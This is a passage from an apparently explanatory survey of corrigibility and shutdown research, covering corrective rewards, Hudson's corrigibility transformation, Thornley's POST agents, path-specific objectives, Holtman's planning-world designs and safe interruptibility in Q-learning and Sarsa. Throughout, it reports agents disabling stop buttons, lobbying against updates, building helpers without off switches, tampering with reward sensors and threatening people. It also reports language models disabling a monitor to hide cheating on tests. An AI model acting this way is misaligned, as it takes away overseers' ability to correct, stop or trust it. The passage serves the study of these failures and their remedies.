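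A stop button often fails this requirement, because the agent can prevent the stop. For these cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a corrective reward. When the agent's goal changes, it receives the reward it could still have expected under the old goal, minus the reward it expects under the new one. The robot with ten steps would receive 9 when its overseers stop it, because it would have worked for nine more steps. Working is then worth 1 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 10, the same as when the planning world leaves out the stop. The path from the button to the reward remains in the causal diagram, but the corrective reward cancels its effect.

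Holtman earlier designed an input-terminal agent with a balancing term of this kind in its reward function. He says it behaves exactly like the counterfactual planner, but he needed dense proofs to establish safety properties that are visible in the edited diagram. The reward method also depends on a correct number, which the agent has to calculate with its own world model, even where that model is inaccurate. Deleting an arrow requires no such calculation. However, a designer can change the reward even of an agent that has no separate planning world to edit.

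### Scoring actions as if the agent refused updates

Both approaches need someone to specify the event or signal that the agent should ignore. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead gives the agent a way to refuse updates that always works and carries no penalty, then removes the agent's reason to refuse. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no reason to avoid changes, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels.

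Each action now pairs a base action, such as working or disabling the button, with a choice to accept or refuse updates. The agent scores each action by estimating the total reward it would expect under its original goal if it took the base action and refused all updates, even if it actually accepts them. Accepting adds a small bonus δ to the score. The agent maximizes only this immediate score (its discount factor is 0), although the estimate within it covers the long term.

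For the robot with ten steps and δ = 0.1, the values are as follows:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Work and agree to stop | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button and refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and agree to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

Once the robot can refuse to stop without losing anything, disabling the button only wastes a step, so working ranks above disabling it. The bonus then makes agreeing to stop better than refusing. Any positive bonus is enough, because it raises the score of both base actions equally. The value of 10 is the same as in Holtman's planning world, but here it describes something the robot could actually do, so the robot can learn the value from experience instead of calculating it in an edited model.

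Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as it would with the original goal until the first update request. The proof assumes that the original reward does not depend on which goal the agent has, and that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's internal goal, apart from the updates themselves. The second assumption fails if people treat an agent differently because they know it accepts corrections, although Hudson expects that the agent would usually benefit from this treatment. The proof also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate and that refusing an update does not reduce its reward. Every other way of preventing an update must reduce the reward at least slightly, because otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid those methods.

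Hudson tested the method in a grid where the agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a goal. On the way it has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of trying to shut it down. Only one tile represents a designated channel. The agent can turn off either tile with a button, and it can also refuse a shutdown request from the designated tile. Hudson wanted it to turn off only the undesignated tile and then walk to the goal, accepting any designated shutdown on the way. The table shows what 64 trained agents per method did when both tiles were active.

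| Training method | Reached the goal | Turned off the designated tile | Refused a designated request | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Small reward for shutdown (2) | 85.9% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% |
| Large reward for shutdown (128) | 85.9% | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% |
| No option to refuse | 48.4% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% |

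The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as possible, given that the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. When both tiles were off from the start, all the transformed agents reached the goal. Simply banning refusal is not enough, because most of the agents that couldn't refuse turned off the designated tile instead.

The result for the large reward is weaker evidence. Agents that earn 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should seek shutdown, but few of them accepted it. All the agents had started with 512 practice episodes in which they refused requests, so this group apparently hadn't learned its best policy in the next 1,024. In a second grid, where agents picked fruit and an update changed which fruit they wanted, a large reward worked about as well as the transformation.

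Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. He gave the models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases without the transformed goal and 1% with it. Models given the transformed goal still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, which is expected because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction, not what it wants. Since Hudson changed only the prompt, the experiment shows that the models could follow the transformed goal as an instruction, but not what they would learn if developers trained them on it.

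### Ignoring how long the agent will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a condition that doesn't depend on describing updates or forms of resistance. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option over another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

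No ordinary reward function can produce such preferences. A POST agent that makes paperclips prefers a long life with ten clips to a long life with five, but it has no preference between a short life with one clip and either of the long ones. If each life had a numerical value, the short life's value would have to equal the values of both long lives, which are unequal. Thornley compares this to a person who chooses at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers the mint with chips to plain mint.

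Thornley argues that the agent wouldn't also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent never faces a choice between fixed lengths. It gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, so its actions only change how likely each length is. He then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all the flavors on a prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the ice cream seller to favor one.

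Together with POST, extended from single lives to probabilities over lives, this assumption implies what Thornley calls neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. In his example, a paperclip maker has two options:

| Option | Shut down after step 1 | Shut down after step 2 | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (probability 0.9) | 3 clips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
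| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (probability 0.1) | 2 clips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting scores 1.8 and allowing it scores 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. It allows shutdown because doing so gives one more clip at both lengths. This works even though the agent's goal of making paperclips is a bad one.

The conclusion that the agent never resists needs two more assumptions. First, for each way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is better at some length of life and at least as good at every other. Second, when the agent has more than two options, it must never choose one that it likes less than another available option. The proof wouldn't apply if resisting also helped the agent make more clips within the same length of life.

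A stronger version, Neutrality+, connects POST with altered world models. An agent that satisfies it maximizes expected utility as if it were certain it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at any moment. If the robot with ten steps assumes a fixed 1/2 probability of being stopped after step 1, working is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. Disabling the button is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5, because the robot assumes that disabling it doesn't change the probability. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, and its forecast for working is correct, unlike the forecast of 10 in Holtman's planning world.

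This difference matters for the robot that drops its load when it stops suddenly. Suppose carrying the load lower reduces total reward by 0.2 but avoids a loss of 1 if the overseers stop the robot. If the planning world leaves out the stop, the precaution has no benefit and the robot doesn't take it. If the planning world includes the stop with a fixed probability of 1/2, the precaution avoids an average loss of 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so the robot takes it. The robot still has no reason to prevent the stop, because its actions can't change the fixed probability.

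In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained such agents with a reward that decreases when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. The agent can't observe which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Simple agents in small grids learned to do this and to pursue their goal well at each length. These experiments support the claim that POST is trainable. Whether capable agents will meet Thornley's other conditions is still a matter of argument.

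Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. Suppose an agent can press a button to choose between a short life with 1 coin to collect and a long life with 100. An agent that chooses at random collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100, and the gap grows without limit as the number of coins in the long life increases. The usual measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a life of the same length.

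Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off keeping his money whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that his agent doesn't make this mistake, because it has no preference for the longer life. That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent still loses the coins. Some loss is unavoidable when people want to stop the agent, because the robot gives up 3.5 by leaving its button alone, whichever method its designers use. The objection is stronger when everyone wants the agent to continue. For example, if an empty battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to spend a step recharging.

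Hudson raises a different problem. Because a POST agent ignores how likely each trajectory length is, it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. It may therefore keep acting for the sake of what happens after the shutdown, even when people are almost certainly about to switch it off.

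## When is removing the incentive not enough?

A robot with no incentive to block its stop button can still block it, for example by leaving a crate on it. Removing an incentive therefore protects a part of the world only if that part stays safe when the agent is indifferent to it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states this condition explicitly while developing a general method for removing incentives.

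The method is for delicate states, which are parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it could be wrong for anyone to write down which beliefs a recommender system should encourage. Leaving beliefs out of the recommender's reward function doesn't remove its incentive to influence them, because they still affect the clicks it is rewarded for. A market price is another example, because an agent could profit by moving it in ways the law may forbid. If the delicate state is the computer that calculates the reward, an agent that tampers with it can also delete the penalty for tampering.

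### Cutting one causal path

The designers divide the world into the delicate state and everything else. The agent then compares its actions in a modified causal model, where an action affects everything else as usual but the delicate state takes the values it would have had under a default action. Farquhar and colleagues call the expected total reward in this model a path-specific objective. The model has no path of arrows from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control that state under the path rule of Everitt and colleagues.

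Suppose a recommender can show a user a calm post or an angry one. After the calm post, the user clicks on five more posts on average. The angry post shortens the user's reading time, which removes one click, but it also makes the user angrier, which adds three. An ordinary agent shows the angry post, because it leads to 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 clicks. The path-specific objective counts clicks as if the user's mood were what it would be after the calm post, which is the default. The angry post is then worth 4 and the calm one 5, so the agent shows the calm one.

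*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the path rule to intention by proving that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting the path therefore also rules out intentional influence, as the paper defines it. *MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to show that agents trained with its method, which optimizes one step at a time, have no incentive to control later states.

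### Choosing the default values

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate state's values in the model:

| Method | Values in the model | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | What the state would become if a trusted policy acted instead | A good simulation of the whole system |
| Assumed natural evolution | What a simple rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
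| Frozen state | The current value | A measurement of the state, and little change over time |

The values chosen for the altered model affect how useful the agent is. If a person is standing in a robot's way but usually walks on after a minute, a robot that plans with the person's state frozen takes a detour, while one that plans with the state's natural evolution waits. Either way, the values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive returns.

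Some older edits fit this scheme. Holtman's input-terminal agent, which applies its current reward function to every future step, uses a frozen state. *Human Control* (2023) shows that causal indifference, a method in which the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence it, also fits. Its model gives the instruction a fixed probability instead of a frozen value.

Designers usually can't work out a path-specific objective from experiments alone, however many they run. The objective combines the effects of two different actions on the same person at the same moment, and the designers can try only one of them. Suppose post A and the default post each make half of all users stay on a site. Staying hardens a user's opinions, and users click on an advertisement only if they stay and have hardened opinions. The objective for post A therefore counts the users who would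 stay after post A and would also have hardened opinions after the default post. That is half of all users if both posts keep the same people, and none if they keep opposite halves. Experiments produce the same data in both cases, because half of the users stay and click whichever post the designers show.

The problem arises whenever something the action changes, such as whether the user stays, affects the reward both directly and through the delicate state. It does not arise for effects within a single time step. Simulators also avoid it, because designers can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers. In other cases, designers have to approximate. The approximation may be wrong about which action is best, but it still removes the incentive as long as the model has no path from the agent's action to the delicate state.

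### A bystander on the short path

In the simplest test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short path.

The person's position is the delicate state, and the path-specific agent plans as if it stayed fixed. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 11 for pushing, which represents what the designers care about. None of the agents receives this penalty in training.

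| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes pushes the person by accident. At the next step, the model holds the person's position fixed in the river, so the short path is worth 10 and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to what happened without having caused it on purpose. But the agent also has no reason to pull the person out, since it gets no reward for a rescue.

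The agent also has no reason to avoid pushing people when pushing them helps it in some other way. Suppose barging past the person also gets the agent to the long path a little sooner, which raises its reward there from 1 to 1.1. The path-specific agent barges past, because the extra 0.1 doesn't depend on the person being in the river. The designers could add a penalty for pushing in this simple world, but they wouldn't know what penalty to write for a truly delicate state.

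### Preferences that drift anyway

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in an existing simulation of a content recommender. Small neural networks choose among ten kinds of article for ten kinds of user and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users become more likely to return when they click, and more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, the program replaces the least successful networks with copies of the most successful ones. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as an ordinary part of the world, since a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

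The edit changed only the score used to choose which networks the program copies. The program calculated this score as if preferences had followed their default values. The baseline policy made random recommendations. Under the assumed natural evolution, each user's preference for their favorite topic grows slightly at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, so the edit removed some of the unwanted influence. The baseline policy slowed the drift slightly more than the other two. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

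Removing the incentive didn't stop users' preferences from drifting, however. Even random recommendations changed them, because people in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. A more accurate recommender makes the drift worse, even when it has no incentive to change preferences. With ten topics, a random recommender shows a user's favorite one time in ten, while a perfectly accurate one shows it every time and so reinforces it ten times as often.

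### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it don't harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. Software engineers similarly distinguish safety from security. For example, requiring users to type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Removing an incentive works best for systems that withstand accidents but not attacks.

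One harmful accident proves that a state is unstable. Proving stability is much harder, because any actions that can deliberately harm a state would also harm it if an agent took them for another reason. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which actions an agent is likely to take. A test with random actions, as in the recommender simulation, can reveal instability, but passing it is only weak evidence of stability, since a competent agent acts very differently from a random one.

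Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for an isolated computer that calculates rewards, or for political preferences, which already withstand many competing influences. But they note that the assumption about politics fails if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize the user, because a recommender that only looks for interesting content will then radicalize people. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a broader concept for such cases, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on something whether that influence is useful to the agent or only a side effect.

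### When another variable gives the same information

The edit can also fail because the agent's learned model uses a substitute for the delicate state. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe a game company that earns money when players buy weapons and uses an algorithm to pick opponents for new players. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more (say, $20 instead of $5). A new player who loses to an expert wielding the mace comes to overrate it and buys one.

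The designers want to remove the incentive to distort players' opinions, so the algorithm has to predict what players would buy if their opinions of the weapons hadn't changed. But players who watch an expert with the mace also learn how to use one. The changed opinion and the new skill always occur together in the data, so either explains the purchases equally well. If the learned model attributes purchases to opinions, it predicts a $5 sale for either opponent and the edit works. If it attributes them to skill, it still predicts a $20 sale after a match against the mace expert, and the algorithm keeps choosing that opponent.

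More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because no player in it has learned to use the mace without also overrating it. Rare exceptions may also mislead the model. For example, an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks could determine how the algorithm treats every player. The problem doesn't arise if the expensive weapon is another sword, because players then learn the same skill from either opponent.

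The path-rule researchers accepted the criticism and pointed out that they had added "instrumental" to the name of their concept to distinguish it from side effects. Armstrong considered the problem more serious than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

Holtman's comment on the post gives a case where the edit does help. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who doesn't click leaves. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the others. Five panda posts earn an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the agent has to assume that opinions stay the same, it expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows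 cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, no edit to the agent's objective could prevent the change.

### Whose preferences to freeze

Freezing a person's preferences raises a further problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values each conspiracy story at −100 at first, but at 100 once he believes in conspiracies. A system that maximizes his moment-to-moment satisfaction over time accepts the initial loss and converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

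A system that maximizes Bob's original preferences leaves him alone. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system measures his preferences. Every story is then worth 100 under these frozen preferences, so the system keeps showing him stories, although he would return to his former self if it stopped. The system has no incentive to control his later preferences, because they no longer count. It keeps him a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of giving him what he wanted at the start.

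Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for people whose preferences change. Each either led to unwanted influence in some cases or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the influence directly. Designers limit how much the system may shift a person's preferences in one step and in total over a longer period. These limits cover side effects, which path-specific objectives don't. But an agent that gains by changing preferences would probably use its whole allowance, just as the robot with a cost limit disabled its button one time in ten. The two approaches therefore complement each other. Both require measuring preferences, and the limits also require judging how much change is normal for a person's age and culture.

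### Other reasons to block the button

Holtman found similar gaps in his own designs. Even in his planning world, where the stop button doesn't stop the agent, other goals can give the agent a reason to block the button. Suppose a paperclip maker can produce 100 clips by ordinary work, or 1,000 if it threatens people into helping. While people can reach the stop button, they press it instead of giving in, so threats work only 5% of the time and yield 50 clips on average. With the button blocked, threats work 60% of the time and yield 600 on average, so the agent blocks the button.

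Holtman's remedy is for people and automated systems to watch for such a move and press the button first. If they would always press it in time, and the agent's model predicts this correctly, the agent gains nothing by trying to block the button. The power limit, which stops the agent when its expected reward is too high, adds some protection. A limit of 300 clips would stop this agent before it acted, but a limit of 700 would not.

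The agent may also damage its controls to get the materials they are made of. For example, the paperclip maker might use its input terminal as scrap. Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of the same materials nearby. Designers have to set this up in the real world and rely on the agent to learn the arrangement correctly.

A more valuable target is the computer that runs the agent. If the reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips, the agent can increase it by changing the sensor or the computer's memory, and it may damage the safety interlocks on the way. Holtman suggests several defenses:

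- A cap on the reward per step limits what tampering can earn. Call the resulting maximum total B.
- Alarm sensors around the computer and the counter trigger a penalty for any intrusion. With a penalty of 200B, even a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected costs 2B on average, more than it could ever gain.
- A decoy button offers a reward larger than B behind a weaker alarm. An agent that finds a way to fool the alarms should go there first, and pressing the decoy shuts it down. The planning world leaves out this shutdown, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

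These measures depend on the agent having an accurate model of the alarms. A very large penalty also gives the agent a reason to build defenses around the protected areas, and these defenses may endanger bystanders. Outside attackers may also be strong enough to break the safety features. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proves that an earlier design works in a large class of worlds, but the proof excludes hostile worlds with such attackers.

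### Helpers without a stop button

An agent may also build a helper agent, and the edit to the first agent's planning world doesn't extend to the helper. Suppose the robot with ten time steps can spend the first one building a helper that works as fast as the robot. In the planning world, the two then work for nine steps and earn 18, while the robot would earn only 10 alone, so it builds the helper.

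The robot would also leave out the helper's stop button. The helper is part of the environment, so an accurate model predicts that a button would stop it. If the overseers pressed that button half the time after the first step, the helper would earn 4.5 instead of 9, and the total would fall to 13.5. Without the button, the helper keeps running when the overseers stop the real robot.

The power limit can help here because it applies to the combined expected reward. A limit of 15 would stop the robot before it built the helper. But if the helper is more productive than expected, the total may not exceed the limit until the helper is running, and the interlock then stops only the robot. Holtman describes the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

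Carey lists agents that copy themselves among the ways a shutdown button can fail. He also proved that, in a class of causal diagrams called shutdown games, an agent won't harm its overseer if the agent is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Editing the agent's world model can't guarantee that the overseer is vigilant.

### When stronger people make the agent more dangerous

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory and behaves exactly like the input-terminal planner. Its reward function values a petrol car at 2 and an electric car at 1. After the sixth step, people update the function to value petrol cars at −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the update. An ordinary agent lobbied whenever lobbying had an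 effect, while the edited agent never did.

Because the agent did not prepare for updates, it could also lose abilities it needed after them. In one variation, the machines for electric cars would break at step 10 unless the agent stopped for maintenance at step 3. The agent skipped the maintenance and soon had nothing useful to build after the update. Adding a penalty to the reward function for neglecting the machines solved this, but designers have to foresee which abilities the agent will need later.

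In another variation, if the factory kept building petrol cars for three steps after the update, people would conclude that the terminal was broken and destroy the petrol machines. This never happens in the real world, where the agent obeys updates, but it does happen in the planning world, where the agent ignores them. The agent therefore has a reason to delay the update, because in the planning world the update leads to an attack. When each lobbying step could delay people's decisions by 0.4 to 0.8 steps, the edited agent lobbied against the real update. When each could delay them by 1 step or more, it didn't, apparently because it could delay the attack directly instead.

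This result complicates another of Holtman's proposals. If designers can read and edit the objects in the agent's world model, they could give the modeled people powerful weapons, so that the agent expects to lose any fight and doesn't start one. This may backfire for the input-terminal agent, because stronger people would do more damage in the imagined attack, giving the agent more reason to keep real people from sending the update.

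Holtman suggests that designers of such an agent could instead remove some of people's real weapons from its model. People would then be more likely to win a fight, because the agent wouldn't prepare for those weapons. But an agent that underestimates its opponents is also more likely to start a fight.

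## Which learning algorithms respond to the real dynamics anyway?

Holtman's edits require a planning world that engineers can change, but many agents don't have one. They act, record what happens, and use an update rule to adjust their estimate of how good each action is. The update rule contains an assumption about what the agent will do next. If that assumption is false, the agent learns as if it had an altered world model, and a single term in the rule can determine whether a robot leaves its stop button alone.

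### Two update rules and a stop button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside for a larger reward. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and people have to shut it down and carry it in. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

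In their remedy, as in Holtman's later design, pressing the button changes the robot's action but not its surroundings, so the record shows the robot standing still as if by choice. What the robot learns from this record depends on the update rule.

Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the estimated future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the program moves one entry toward a target, which combines the reward r with the value of the next state s′:

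Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent carried out

Suppose the robot in the ten-step example doesn't discount rewards and can't observe whether someone has pressed the button. From runs without a press, Q-learning estimates that working from step 2 onward is worth 9. It uses this 9 even in runs where the overseers have just stopped the robot, because working still has the highest value in the table for step 2. Working at step 1 is therefore worth 10 and disabling the button is worth 9, so the robot leaves the button alone.

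Sarsa uses the entry for the action that actually followed. In half of the runs that action is standing still, which leads only to more standing still and is worth 0. Working is therefore worth 1 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 5.5, so the robot disables the button. Q-learning learns the value from the edited planning world, and Sarsa learns the value from the true model.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during learning, it acts in the long run as well as the best policy would if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. In their counterexample, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in one state for 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to another for 1 per step, worth 2. If people interrupt it in the second state at least half the time, moving there is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns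 to stay in the first state, and its value remains 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy, however long it learns. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption prevents the agent from taking that action.

They also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

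Like Holtman's input-terminal agent, an agent that learns to ignore interruptions doesn't prepare for them, even if its owners stop it every night at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### How interruptions get back into the values

The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the agent explores enough, which means trying every action in every state infinitely often. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) repeats this condition in the multi-agent setting.

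A stop button that always works prevents this. Suppose the robot can now observe that someone has pressed the button. It never gets to work in a "pressed" state, so the table entry for working there keeps the starting value the programmer gave it. If that value is 0, working at step 1 is worth 1 + ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 5.5, and the Q-learning robot disables the button, as the Sarsa robot did.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail sometimes. In one of their schedules, it succeeds with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the interruption fails 10% of the time after 100 visits and 1% of the time after 10,000. Those failure rates may be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly for a real machine's emergency stop.

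The training data must also record the action the agent actually carried out. When Leike and colleagues tested neural networks on their grid with the freezing tile, a deep version of Q-learning called Rainbow ignored the button that turns off the freezing, but only after they changed the program to learn from the action the agent carried out (up) instead of the one the network had proposed (left). Otherwise Q-learning would have treated the freezing as part of how the world works and taken it into account, just as Holtman's agents would treat a button that cut the power to the motors as part of how the world works.

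Leike and colleagues also turned off Rainbow's usual multi-step update, which adds up several real rewards before it uses an estimate from the table. Those rewards reflect any interruption. With four of them in the target, a run in which the overseers stop the ten-step robot counts as 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 7 instead of 10. Working then averages 8.5, less than the 9 from disabling the button. An engineer who turned the multi-step update back on to speed up learning could remove the protection without noticing.

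### Four objectives and the worlds they assume

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the theory from interruptions to anything that makes an agent's actions differ from the ones its policy selects, such as a safety constraint, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. When nothing modifies the actions, it equals the policy's own probability, π(a | s).

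Reinforcement learning algorithms differ in their mathematical objectives, but these all lead to the same policies in an ordinary decision process. Langlois and Everitt showed that when something modifies the actions, each objective instead yields the best policy for a different world, except that the last one in the table doesn't always have a solution.

| Objective | Algorithm | What the learned policy takes into account |
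|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Every modification, now and later |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No modifications |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No modifications |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Modifications of later actions, but not of the current one |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move toward those that get the most reward, so anything that affects total reward affects the policy they learn. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary rule, uses the next action the agent carried out. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, as Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version does.

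An agent can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer toward situations where people interfere less, for example by disabling a switch beforehand. It can also shape its current action, or the policy itself, so as not to trigger the interference. Evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither incentive.

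Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows, while Sarsa is on-policy and learns about its own behavior. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

Langlois and Everitt also proved that the algorithms reach these objectives when the values fit in a finite table. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified world if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. For virtual Sarsa, the agent must also come to choose the highest-valued action. Empirical Sarsa needs the same conditions and converges only if its objective has a solution. No general method ensures that the agent visits every pair. In an ordinary decision process, acting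 at random a small fraction of the time usually does, but a modification can block the random actions too.

### The switch and the whisky

The two researchers tested all four algorithms on versions of two grids from Leike and colleagues, with 15 training runs per algorithm and 10⁸ steps per run. Off-Switch is the grid with the freezing tile. In Whisky-Gold, the agent walks toward gold and can pick up whisky on the way. The whisky earns a small reward, but it makes most of the agent's later actions random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the gold.

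| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both grids. Q-learning values the flask as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold after drinking. The same error makes it leave the switch alone. Whether the error protects or harms depends on whether the designers want the agent to account for the modification.

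The result for the switch is experimental and doesn't strictly follow from the theorem. In this version of the grid, an interruption moves the agent to a cell where it never carries out an action of its own choice, which violates the exploration condition. Virtual Sarsa also alternated between strategies in some runs, probably because the learning rate was fixed. In a third environment, where a supervisor checked the policy in simulation before letting it act, the algorithms again differed in how much they took the oversight into account.

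Designers can get the desired behavior in both grids by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the agent intended after drinking, its stumbling becomes part of the world's dynamics and Q-learning avoids the flask. For the switch, they record the action the agent carried out. But they have to know in advance which modifications the agent should ignore, and Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends only on the state and what the policy would do there. It would not work for a supervisor whose interventions depend on the whole network.

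This choice isn't available with multi-step updates. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky when its update target includes three real rewards, but with the same setting, interruptions also affect the values it learns.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Some learners ignore part of the real dynamics because they optimize only for the present. A news site's recommender that learns to predict clicks could raise its accuracy by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Ordinary training treats the users as fixed and rewards only better prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve its score. An "auto-induced shift" is a change in the data that the learner itself causes.

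"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" investigates whether a hidden incentive stays hidden when developers add population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, a program compares the learners' scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward each learner trains on stays the same.

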